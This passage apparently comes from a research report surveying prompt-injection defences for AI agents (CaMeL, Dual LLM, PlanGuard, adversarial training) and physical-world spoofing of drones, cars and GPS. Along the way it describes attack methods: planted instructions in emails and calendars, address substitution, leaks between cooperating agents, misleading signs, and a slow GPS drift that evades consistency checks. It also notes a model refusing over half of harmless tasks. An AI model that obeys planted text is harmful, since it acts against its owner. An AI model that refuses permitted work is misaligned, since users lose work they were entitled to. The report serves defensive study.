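A few sentences of firm instructions worked best, which is encouraging because anyone can add them. One Gemini model's job completion rate rose 42.4 percentage points with them, perhaps because planted instructions no longer diverted it, while Gemma-3-12B's fell 16.9 points. Paraphrasing made two of the five models slightly easier to attack.

Marking worked much better here than spotlighting did in tests by He and colleagues. The warning after each passage may explain part of the difference, and so may their use of attacks that imitate labels.

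The poor results for classifiers are weak evidence about filters built for prompt injection, because Qwen Guard and Llama Guard are general safety filters for chat. Liu's best results came from a filter trained on agent-style text. The comparison is also incomplete, because for four of the five models the researchers ran the firm instructions, marking and paraphrasing on only seven of the ten jobs.

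In a separate test, training with Meta-SecAlign cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 11.5% on a small Llama model and from 29.6% to 7.8% on a large one. The small model's remaining rate is still many times the 0.8% that He and colleagues measured on AgentDojo, so a defence that stops nearly all attacks in one environment can let many through in another.

All the rates from the judge may be too low. Nguyen and colleagues compared its decisions with those of human reviewers on a sample that deliberately included many difficult cases, and it missed 24 of the 60 attacks the reviewers considered successful.

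### When more training attacks gave a weaker defence

Developers who train a model to resist planted instructions need examples of attacks, which they often generate with another model. In a study by He and colleagues, which Zorz reported in November 2026, agents trained on more attacks were easier to hijack.

The researchers used two published attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each is a language model that writes planted instructions and receives a reward when the target agent carries one out, so it learns to write more effective ones. They ran both generators against two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 560 practice tasks and kept every successful attack. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The attack counts were much closer against Llama-3.1-8B, at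 1,783 and 1,671.

The researchers then trained each model on each collection in two ways. In the copying method, the model learned to repeat the actions it would have taken without the attack. In the reward method, it tried the task itself and received a reward only if it finished the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

They tested the trained models on 40 different tasks from AgentDojo with three attacks that they had not used in training. One was ChatInject. The other two rewrote an attack over about 250 attempts per task, using the results of earlier ones. For each model, the table gives the number of tasks hijacked by the most successful of the three attacks. The last column is for a third generator, PIPETTE-Red, which the researchers built.

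| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reward | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, copying | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of four comparisons, but only the first difference is large, and the others amount to one or two tasks. The main result therefore depends mostly on one pair of trained models. The researchers also chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an untrained Qwen3-4B, so the rates don't apply to tasks in general.

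He and colleagues think the generators kept repeating themselves. Once a generator finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can earn more rewards by reusing it on other tasks. Both generators have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had already reported that it could satisfy its variety measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of such variations learns to resist one trick but may remain vulnerable to others.

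To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe the trick behind each successful attack, and grouped the descriptions into 32 basic techniques. They measured how well the techniques found so far could explain the ChatInject attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stopped improving early. PIPETTE-Red reached about 0.60. These scores fit the explanation, but a language model produced them, and nobody has checked its ratings against human judgement.

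PIPETTE-Red makes repetition unprofitable by adding an extra reward for new techniques:

$$r=s\,(1-E)$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it didn't, and $E$ measures how well existing techniques explain the attack. A reworded old trick has an $E$ close to 1 and earns almost nothing extra. A new trick that works can earn nearly the full amount, while meaningless text earns nothing because it doesn't work.

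Training on PIPETTE-Red's attacks gave the strongest defence in all four comparisons. Its collections were also the largest, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B and 2,112 on the Llama model, so the study can't show exactly how much variety contributed. It suggests that the number of examples is a poor guide to their value, but not that more examples do harm. A vendor that advertises training on thousands of attacks should be able to say how many different techniques those attacks used.

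Liu's results suggest that the examples should also vary in form, since PIGuard's training data included most of the τ-bench attacks, yet it still missed nearly half of them inside tool outputs. Developers also need to include many ordinary tasks in the training set. The copying method gave lower hijack rates than the reward method for both models and all three collections. But with RL-Hammer's or PISmith's attacks, it cut the share of harmless tasks the Llama model could complete from 40.2% to about 16%, so the model may have seemed more secure partly because it did less.

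A related weakness of the reward method is that a model that ignores the attack but gives up on the user's task receives the same zero as one that obeys the attacker, so the reward doesn't distinguish between these mistakes. PIPETTE, the full system from He and colleagues, adds feedback on individual words. It also trains the model to check before each action whether the text it has just read is meant to redirect it, and whether the action serves the user's request. With this training, Qwen3-4B completed 65.0% of harmless tasks, slightly more than before, and the average success rate of fixed attacks fell to 0.5%.

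Adaptive attacks still sometimes succeeded. The stronger of the two rewriting methods, from *The Attacker Moves Second*, hijacked GPT-OSS-20B on 37 of the 40 tasks before PIPETTE training and on four afterwards. These tests used a small model as the attacker and gave it about 250 attempts per task, and the researchers acknowledge that a larger budget might achieve more. Someone attacking the household could make those attempts privately on his own copy of the agent and send the owner only the email that worked.

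## Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Filters and training make planted instructions less likely to work, but the model that reads untrusted text still chooses what to do next. Several designs separate these two jobs by using only the owner's request to decide what the agent may do, before the component making that decision has read any untrusted text.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, argue that untrusted input should be unable to trigger a harmful action once an agent has taken it in. They doubt that any general-purpose agent built on current models can meet this standard reliably, so they look for more limited agents that are still useful. The most restricted kind uses the model only to match a request to a command from a fixed list, and never shows the model the command's result. Such an agent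 could turn down the heating on request, but it couldn't read email, so instructions hidden in an email couldn't affect it.

### Planning before reading

A plan-then-execute agent can read mail and still be partly protected from instructions hidden in it. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes the agent as writing its whole plan before it takes in any outside data, then keeping that plan fixed. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. The plan has two steps, reading the calendar and sending an email to the boss's address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the address, which is already in the plan. It can still change what the email says, because the model writes the email after reading the calendar.

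The agent also has to plan without seeing untrusted text from earlier in the conversation. In the attack on Gemini by Nassi and colleagues, the instruction in the calendar title took effect one message later, when the user said thanks. If the agent still had the title in its context when it planned its reply, it might well include opening the window in the new plan.

A fixed plan also protects less when its tools are powerful. Suppose a file-sorting assistant commits to two ordinary commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that planted text could still make it find private files and move them to a public drive.

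### Two models

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed a stricter separation. One model, the planner, takes the owner's requests and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. A second, isolated model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them.

When the owner asks for a summary of his latest email, the planner instructs the controller to fetch the email and store it as VAR1, then to get a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the email to the isolated model, stores the summary as VAR2, and shows VAR2 to the owner when the planner instructs it to. The planner never receives the text of the email or the summary, so an order planted in the email to open the window reaches only the isolated model, which can't open anything.

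The planner may see an isolated model's answer if ordinary software can confirm that it is one of a few permitted values. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that looks for invoices by giving each file to a separate isolated model, which may answer only yes or no. An attacker can get a malicious file counted as an invoice, but can't use it to affect how the agent treats the other files.

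Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and worse to use. The protection also fails if a single mistake lets untrusted text reach the planner, or if the owner pastes a stranger's text into his own request.

The design also had a flaw he had not noticed. Suppose the owner asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The isolated model has to find the address, and text planted in the notes can make it return an attacker's address instead. The planner then sends the document to the attacker. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of such designs, finds the same limit. An injection can't add an action, but it can make the plan use a wrong answer.

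### One request in CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, March 2025) was the first widely discussed attempt to protect the answers as well as the plan. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) and *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explain how it works. The planner writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each action, it checks those labels against a policy.

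Suppose the owner of the household agent says, "Send the agenda from tomorrow's invitation to the people attending." A neighbour organised the meeting, and a guest who can edit the invitation has planted two things in its description. One is an order to open the bedroom window. The other is an outsider's address, listed as if it belonged to someone attending. The planner sees only the owner's sentence and a description of the available tools, and it might write this:

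```
event  = get_event("tomorrow")
agenda = isolated_model("Find the agenda", event)
people = isolated_model("Find the attendees' addresses", event)
send_email(to=people, subject="Tomorrow's agenda", body=agenda)
```

The planted order arrives in the first line as part of `event`. The isolated model reads it in the second and third lines, and the order may completely corrupt its output, but the model can only return a value. The interpreter runs only the steps in the program, none of which involves a window. At worst, the order ends up in `agenda` and the agent emails it to the neighbours. The interpreter can also require `people` to be a list of email addresses, which would keep a sentence about windows out of it.

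The planted address has the right form, so it gets into `people`, and the last line would send it the agenda. Only the labels can stop this. When the interpreter makes a value $c$ from two others, $a$ and $b$, it can combine their labels like this:

$$\text{sources}(c)=\text{sources}(a)\cup\text{sources}(b)\qquad \text{readers}(c)=\text{readers}(a)\cap\text{readers}(b)$$

A value made from two others has the sources of both, and only people who may read both may read it. Everything in `people` therefore has the invitation as a source, which means someone other than the owner may have written it. Only the owner and the guests on the calendar's own list may read `agenda`.

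The household's policy might let the interpreter send an email without asking the owner if each recipient was either specified by the owner or is already allowed to read everything in the email. The real guests qualify because they can already read the invitation. The outsider meets neither condition, so the interpreter refuses to send the email or asks the owner first.

An attacker could get past this policy by adding the outsider to the guest list, but he would gain little, since the calendar would already have shown that guest the agenda. The risk would be far greater if the owner had asked the agent to send the guests his alarm code. But only the owner would be authorized to read the code, so the policy would block the email to everyone, including the real guests, until he approved it.

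The separation also helps with privacy. Willison notes that the isolated model could be a small one running on the user's own machine, because its task is easier than the planner's. The company that runs the planner would then never see the user's mail.

### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a set of simulated tools with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, Slack messaging, banking and travel. AgentDojo also includes 35 attacker goals, which testers plant in the tools' output. The first version of the CaMeL paper, which Willison quotes, claimed that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks with comparable task performance.

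Other teams have confirmed CaMeL's security but found a much larger loss in task performance. *AutoDojo* (2026) gives results with and without CaMeL on three of the four groups of tasks. The task columns come from runs with no attacker.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks succeeding, no defence | Attacks succeeding, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 58.6% | 0.0% |
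| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 6.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 50.4% | 0.3% |

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks in the whole benchmark, and that none of 629 attacks succeeded. *AgentSys* (2026) reports almost the same completion rate with GPT-4o-mini, and that CaMeL used 6.09 million tokens, more than twice as many as either of two rival designs that also restrict the agent from outside the model. Both papers promote a competing system, so their researchers had little reason to tune CaMeL carefully. But Nikolaou and colleagues, who are extending CaMeL, also found that it completed only 49 of the 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5.

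The researchers found two separate causes of failure. In 22 tasks, CaMeL's policies allowed the plan, but it didn't do what the user wanted. The researchers expect better planning models to help here. In at least 17 other tasks, the policies blocked the plan even though no attacker was present.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on the policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks CaMeL completed. CaMeL blocked every attack with the checks on, but with one model, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded when they were off. An owner who turns off the checks because they are annoying would still have a fixed plan, but little protection against a planted address.

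Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, isolated the other cause by running CaMeL with no policies. On AssetOpsBench, a test in which several agents share professional tasks, models still completed 21.6 percentage points fewer tasks on average with CaMeL than without it. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the loss was 13.4 points. CaMeL has difficulty partly because the planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any. The researchers had to add a full description of each tool's output format before CaMeL worked reasonably well.

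AgentDojo is also becoming less informative. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues on a version for several agents, no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, and Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the environment with attacks. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a recent model resisted every original AgentDojo attack selected for the test, with or without a defence, but newly generated attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time. CaMeL cut that to 2.5% and completed 27.5% of the tasks, while a detector called PromptArmor allowed 7.5% and completed 90%. Every figure is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases, so the difference between CaMeL and PromptArmor may be only two successful attacks. Unless the agent controls the front door, many owners would accept that difference for an agent that completes three times as many tasks.

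### PlanGuard

*PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) changes the agent less. It lets the agent read everything and work as usual, but compares each action the agent proposes with a plan from a separate model that has seen only the user's request and the list of tools.

PlanGuard compares each action's tool and settings, such as the email tool with a recipient and a message, with the isolated plan. If both match exactly, the action goes ahead. If the tool isn't in the plan, PlanGuard blocks the action. If only the settings differ, another model judges whether the difference is harmless (for example, "lastweek" instead of "last_week") or a sign that someone has redirected the agent.

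The researchers tested PlanGuard on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases by Zhan and colleagues. Planted instructions succeeded in 72.8% of cases without PlanGuard and in none with it. Exact matching alone also stopped every attack, but it blocked 27% of harmless actions in one half of the benchmark and 38% in the other. Adding the judging model reduced these rates to 0.97% and 3.28%.

The starting rate of 72.8% is artificially high, because the researchers told the agent that it must carry out any command in a tool's output. They did this to test PlanGuard apart from the model's own resistance to such commands. They used only one model, DeepSeek-V3.2.

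The perfect score also depends on the benchmark's attacks, all of which exact matching could stop by itself. The results therefore give little evidence of whether the judging model can recognise an attack that uses a permitted tool with the wrong settings. That model also reads the agent's explanation for the action, which planted text may have influenced. Gong and Deng argue that deceiving the judge this way would be hard because an attacker would have to fit his text into a field such as a date or a currency. However, they didn't test any adaptive attacks, and the body of an email would give an attacker much more room.

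PlanGuard acknowledges that its method can't check details that the request leaves out. If the owner says "Pay the bill in the email", the isolated plan can be used to confirm that the owner requested a payment, but not to check the amount or the account. CaMeL's plan has the same gap, but its labels would at least record that the account number came from a stranger's email.

### Requests that depend on what the agent reads

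All these designs have trouble when the owner wants the agent to act on something it hasn't read yet. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues thought this would seldom matter for an email and calendar assistant, because the choice and order of its actions should rarely depend on untrusted text. That seems right for sending an agenda, but less so for "Deal with the plumber's message", since the plumber may want a new appointment, a photo of the boiler or the gate left open.

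The planner could write a program that covers every possibility, but such a program can let untrusted text choose actions again. One AgentDojo task tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on this task without policy checks, the planner twice followed the user's request faithfully by writing a loop that read each instruction and called whichever tool it required. This let the attacker choose any action, and both attacks succeeded.

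No label can fully protect this kind of task. In another banking case, the user tells the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker replaces the file's contents. The real and false files have the same source, so a policy must allow both or block both. Garby and colleagues found that several independent systems fail on this case, and CaMeL's designers do not count it among the attacks they try to stop.

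The safest approach for the household is to split the task in two. The agent shows the owner what the plumber wants, and if the owner agrees, he gives the agent that instruction himself as a new request. This takes him a moment for each message, which is tolerable for a plumber but probably not for an office with hundreds of requests a day.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen depend even more on what they see, because they can't know where a button is until they look. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the planner writes a program in advance with branches for what the screen might show. An isolated model then looks at the screen and reports which case applies. This restores some flexibility, but someone who controls part of the screen can influence which branch the agent takes.

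Existing benchmarks may understate how much flexibility matters. *AgentDyn* (2026) compared five defences on AgentDojo and on a new test with more changeable tasks. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed about half the tasks under attack in both tests. Most of the defences kept it above that level on AgentDojo, but every defence applied to GPT-4o sharply reduced its completion rate on the new test.

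A fixed plan is also a poor fit for agents that type commands, since one command can do almost anything. *INFUSE* tested a simplified gate based on CaMeL's principle, with permissions taken only from the user's request. The gate barely changed the attack success rate. It lacked CaMeL's full interpreter and isolated model, so the result isn't evidence against CaMeL itself, but it does suggest that checking commands just before they run can't replace the rest of the design.

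### Writing the policies

CaMeL's designers concede that users must specify and update the policies that set who may read an agenda and which addresses the agent may write to. They also concede that people who are constantly asked for approval get tired and start agreeing to everything. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies himself. He hopes for well-chosen defaults and a clear interface, which a family would certainly need.

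CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks a plan against a set of rules before the agent acts. If the plan breaks a rule, the planner receives an example of how it does so and can try again. This spares the owner from dealing with tasks that fail halfway through because of a rule the planner could have followed.

CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about the order of events, which CaMeL can't easily express because it judges each action separately. A household might require the agent to close every window it opens, or to get approval before it unlocks the door. In a simulated security office, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans the researchers had prepared, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that CaMeL wasn't designed for, so the comparison shows what the extension adds but doesn't measure how often such plans occur. Some facts, such as who wrote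 an invitation, are unknown until the program runs, so CaMeL still has to check them then.

The labels can miss information revealed by a program's choices. Suppose a program answers "yes" or "no" to a stranger depending on a private note about when the family is away. Neither word is copied from the note, but the answer reveals information in it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that a secret can leak when labels follow data but ignore such choices. CaMeL tracks these choices, but Garby and colleagues found that it updates labels only on the branch a program takes, so a program can still reveal a secret through a step it skips.

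One response was to build a system whose label tracking could be verified with machine-checked proofs. A plan that treats a stranger's text as trustworthy must include an explicit instruction to do so, which a reviewer can find. On the banking tasks, the system's agent completed about as many as CaMeL did without its policies, and resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both failures, the plan had declared the attacker's text trustworthy.

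### Passing requests to other agents

CaMeL's protection can also disappear when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague called Julie on Slack. One agent read the database, another coordinated the work, and the third sent messages. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address.

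The first two agents kept to their plans. But the coordinator included the summary, which contained the planted instruction, in its request to the third agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and added the email to its plan.

Their remedy is to send a request in two parts, an instruction that the receiving planner may read and a set of values that it may not. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains material from a tool. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the two-part requests. The extra protection lowered the task completion rate on AssetOpsBench by 3.2 percentage points. The method works only if the receiving agent also keeps the parts separate, and the household cannot make a plumber's booking agent do that.

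### False answers within a permitted plan

A stranger can also do harm without adding an action or redirecting an email. If the owner asks whether any of today's mail is urgent, planted text can make the isolated model answer no. The owner then misses a warning from the bank, even though the plan ran as written.

The danger is greater when the answer determines what the agent does. Suppose the owner has told the agent to open the windows if the gas company reports a leak. The planner writes a program with that condition, a false warning arrives, and the isolated model correctly identifies the message as a leak report. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, but don't consider it a breach of the plan, because the owner's request already allowed for opening the windows. A policy could require that the warning come from the company's verified address, but a verified sender can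 still send a false warning, so the agent would also have to check for gas.

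## Checking claims about the world before acting on them

A false gas warning can make the household agent open the windows even if it refuses all commands from strangers. A car that brakes for pedestrians and a drone that looks for an empty roof to land on have the same weakness. An attacker who controls what these systems take to be true can choose their actions, even if their rules are sensible.

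### Printed signs that steer drones and cars

Some experimental drones and vehicles use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. Designers hope its general knowledge will help in situations they didn't foresee. But the model also reads any writing in front of the camera. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a stranger could use a sign to change such a system's decisions.

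The researchers assume the attacker can't touch the vehicle, break into its software or alter the camera's picture. He can only put a sign where the camera will see it, perhaps on a roof he owns or on a screen he can blank afterwards. He also knows the vehicle's task and its model's standing instructions, and he can try out signs on the model beforehand. Learning the standing instructions may be the hardest part, although the researchers say product documentation often discloses them.

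The attack was tested on three simulated tasks. A drone making an emergency landing had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one, and the attacker's sign presented the crowded roof as the right place to land. A driving system called DriveLM used six camera views to choose an action, such as braking for people on a crossing, and the sign carried an instruction to do something else. A drone system called CloudTrack was looking for a police patrol car, and the attacker put a police label on an ordinary car.

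The landing and tracking images came from a simulator. The driving images were real street photographs from a public collection, with the signs added digitally. The whole set was small, at just over a hundred images.

According to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, the researchers also ran a physical test with a small robotic car in the corridors of a university building. They parked a second robotic car in its path, so the correct command was to stop. They then put a printed sign on the second car or off to one side, took pictures with the first car's camera in different lighting, and recorded whether the model's command was to drive on.

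They tested two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller open model InternVL2.5 8B. They did not test a commercial robotaxi. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted. For the three simulated tasks, the results come from images they had not used to design the signs.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
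| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Aerial tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Robotic car, sign on the car ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic car, sign to one side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The columns without a sign show the mistakes each model makes when it isn't under attack. InternVL made the attacker's preferred driving decision a third of the time with no attacker present, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. A model with that error rate shouldn't be driving, even if no one attacks it. GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes without a sign but was easier to mislead with one, which the researchers attribute to its better reading ability.

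Published success rates for these tests differ. The introduction to the paper's second version gives up to 95.5% for tracking, and both UC Santa Cruz and The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* repeat that figure. The paper's results table has 92.0% for GPT-4o and 92.5% for InternVL, on the images used to design the signs. The slides for a conference talk by Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2026), also titled *CHAI*, give 92% as the maximum, so 95.5% is probably a leftover or a mistake.

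The landing figure in the table is 72.75%, which matches the 72.8% in the introduction, but UC Santa Cruz reports 68.1%, perhaps from an earlier version. The Decoder reports both 68.1% and 92%. The 92% comes from a separate simulation in which the drone flew the whole approach and debris covered the dangerous roof. Without a sign, that drone chose the clear roof every time. The driving figure of 81.8% and the claim of at least 87% on the real vehicle also match the table, but both are for GPT-4o only.

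Not every sign works. In one example, DriveLM ignored two signs and kept waiting for the pedestrians. But the successful signs still worked on most images after the researchers added artificial rain. Some also worked in Chinese, Spanish or a mixture of Spanish and English, so a bystander might not realise what a sign was for.

The landing and tracking signs carried false claims and the driving signs carried orders, but the models didn't distinguish between them. In the robotic car test, GPT-4o mentioned the car ahead and the danger of hitting it in its written reasoning, then took the order on the sign as evidence that it was safe to move. A rule against obeying strangers might not have helped, because the model had interpreted the stranger's order as information about the road.

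### Signs a robot should believe

A car has to read road signs, so it can't filter out all writing. Authentication can also block legitimate instructions. Burbano and colleagues think it could work for a smart speaker that serves one household, but not on a public street or in a disaster zone, where a stranger may have good reason to redirect a robot. They conclude that a robot has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its surroundings and mission. They suggest several kinds of defence but did not test any.

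Checking the robot's task for tampering won't reveal the problem either. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) describes an attacker who leaves a printed notice on a counter or an appliance. The language model receives the notice as part of what the robot observes, while the owner's instruction stays unchanged. The experiment simulated this by adding text to the robot's list of observations, so it doesn't show how reliably a real camera would pick up such a notice.

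*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) tested a defence meant to separate useful signs from misleading ones. In one test, a user asked a robotic arm to put a toy rabbit in a box, and a handwritten sign nearby warned that the paint was still wet. Without the defence, an agent built on GPT-4o ignored the warning and moved the toy. In another test, the unprotected agent refused a reasonable request because a nearby artwork contained words that sounded like an instruction to stop. With the defence, the arm heeded the warning and ignored the artwork.

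These demonstrations are encouraging, but the defence seems to work by judging whether the text is relevant to the task. A false warning about wet paint would be just as relevant as a true one. To find out whether the warning was true, the robot would have to examine the paint or ask someone.

### A false traffic jam and a false news report

In February 2020, The Guardian's *Berlin artist uses 99 phones to trick Google into traffic jam alert* reported that the artist Simon Weckert had pulled a handcart of 99 second-hand phones through Berlin. Google Maps showed a traffic jam on one of the main bridges over the Spree. NDTV explained that Google estimates traffic from the number and speed of phones on a street. The 99 phones moving at walking pace looked like many slow cars.

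Each phone had its own SIM card and was navigating with Maps, according to Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020). Weckert had to keep the cart moving for a jam to appear. Most of these details come from Weckert, who confirmed in Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020) that the stunt was real.

Each phone reported its location and speed accurately, so Google could have verified every message and still shown the jam. The error was assuming that many phones meant many vehicles. A delivery robot that used the map to plan its route would have avoided an open road.

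On 23 April 2013, attackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a single false message saying that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 1% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly once the news agency and the White House denied the story. Trading programs that react to headlines probably added to the fall, though it is hard to know by how much.

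The message came from the agency's real account, so checking the sender would not have exposed it. Traders could have looked for other witnesses instead, since television crews and rival reporters work at the White House all day and none of them had reported an explosion. But a trader who waits for a second newsroom to confirm a report loses money whenever the report is true, because others will already have sold. Corroboration takes time, so an attacker will prefer targets that have to act quickly.

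### False satellite positions

A satellite navigation receiver works out its position from the time that signals take to arrive from several satellites. The signals are very weak when they reach the ground. Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea* explains that an attacker can therefore drown them out (jamming) or imitate them so that the receiver calculates a false position (spoofing).

Attackers often combine jamming with false signals. In Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind*, Ramsey Faragher, head of the Royal Institute of Navigation, explains that jamming first makes the receiver lose the real satellites. The receiver then searches for anything that resembles them and locks on to the false signals, which the attacker transmits more strongly than the jamming.

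On 10 May 2025, the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground on its way from Sudan to Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. The position on its navigation display had jumped hundreds of miles south, according to Down To Earth, and the crew became disoriented. Salvage took more than five weeks.

Spoofing probably caused the MSC Antonia to run aground, but nobody has proved it. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* reported that several maritime data companies had concluded spoofing was the likely cause, but that the ship's operator had not confirmed it. gCaptain adds that a British monitoring office had received several reports of interference in the Red Sea the day before. It also shows, alongside a satellite image, an analysis of the ship's transmitted positions that attributes the stray southern ones to interference.

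A crew or a computer should easily recognize a sudden jump of hundreds of miles in a ship's reported position as false. But they then have to find the ship's real position, possibly while close to shallow water. Inside GNSS notes that most commercial ships rely heavily on satellite positions, often without comparing them with radar, landmarks or motion sensors.

Interference can also affect ships that nobody meant to attack. Hunt (2026), in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*, reported that it disrupted navigation on more than 1,100 commercial ships around the Gulf on 28 February 2026, when the US and Israel began their strikes on Iran. Some of the ships appeared to be at airports or at a nuclear power plant. Armed forces in the Gulf use interference to throw drones and missiles off course.

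Similar interference may have sent armed drones into the wrong country. On 25 March 2026, a Ukrainian drone hit the chimney of an Estonian power station. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) reported that officials and analysts considered Russian jamming and spoofing a likely cause. Small navigation errors could also have contributed, because they can grow over long distances and the targets were up to 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine. By December, Estonia had counted 39 entries by Ukrainian drones, and Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) still listed route-setting mistakes as a possible cause.

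### Testing whether a position is consistent

The simplest test is whether the reported movement is physically possible. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) reports that a container ship near Los Angeles briefly appeared to be travelling at more than 100 knots on 29 January 2026. No container ship can move that fast, so software could have rejected the reading without knowing its cause, which was probably a GPS test. A tanker in the same area appeared to exceed 30 knots. That is also much too fast for a tanker, but a check that rejected only ship speeds above 40 knots would have accepted the reading.

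A stricter test compares the reported position with the vehicle's own movements. Suppose a drone checks its position once a second. To predict where it should be along its route, it takes the last position it accepted and adds the distance its motion sensors have measured since then. It then subtracts this prediction from the satellite position to get a gap $d$, in metres.

The sensors and the satellite position both contain small errors, so the gap is rarely zero even when nobody is interfering. Suppose it averages zero with a standard deviation of 5 metres and follows a normal distribution. Then 95% of honest gaps lie within 1.96 standard deviations of zero, and a 95% test rejects a position when

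$$|d|>1.96\times5=9.8\text{ metres}$$

A spoofed jump of 300 metres fails this test immediately. But the test also rejects 5% of genuine positions, which at one check a second means three false alarms a minute. The drone can safely ignore a single rejected position and keep flying on its predicted position, but it can't land every time the test rejects one. If it landed only for gaps above 20 metres (four standard deviations), it would have a false alarm about once every four hours of flight.

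A patient attacker can avoid both limits by first transmitting the drone's true position, then shifting the transmitted position a further half a metre away each second. The drone bases each prediction on a position that already includes the earlier shifts, so the average gap between the predicted and transmitted positions is only half a metre. The chance of rejection rises from 5.0% to 5.1%, too small a change to notice. After ten minutes, the drone could be about 300 metres off its route.

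The drone can catch some of this drift by keeping a second prediction that uses only its motion sensors from take-off onwards. The false movement can't affect that prediction, so after $t$ seconds the average gap is $0.5t$ metres. Unfortunately, the errors of motion sensors also grow. If they add 0.2 metres to the standard deviation for each second of flight, the average gap exceeds the limit when

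$$0.5\,t>1.96\sqrt{5^2+(0.2\,t)^2}$$

This happens after about 32 seconds, when the false position is 16 metres out. But if the attacker moves it at only 0.3 metres a second, the drone may never detect the drift, because the limit grows faster than the average gap.

A landmark works better because its position doesn't drift. If the drone's camera recognises a church tower that is on its map, the drone can calculate its position afresh, with an error that doesn't depend on how long it has been flying. If that gap also had a standard deviation of 5 metres, the slower drift would reach the 9.8-metre limit in about half a minute. The drone needs recognisable landmarks and weather clear enough to see them. A ship near the coast can do the same with radar, but one in the open ocean has few landmarks.

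### Many reports from one attacker

Agreement between several sources is good evidence only if they could have been wrong separately. Suppose that the household has a gas leak on one day in 10,000, and that a given source is 20 times more likely to send a warning on a day with a leak than on a day without one. If $k$ sources send warnings, and their errors have nothing to do with one another, the odds of a leak are approximately

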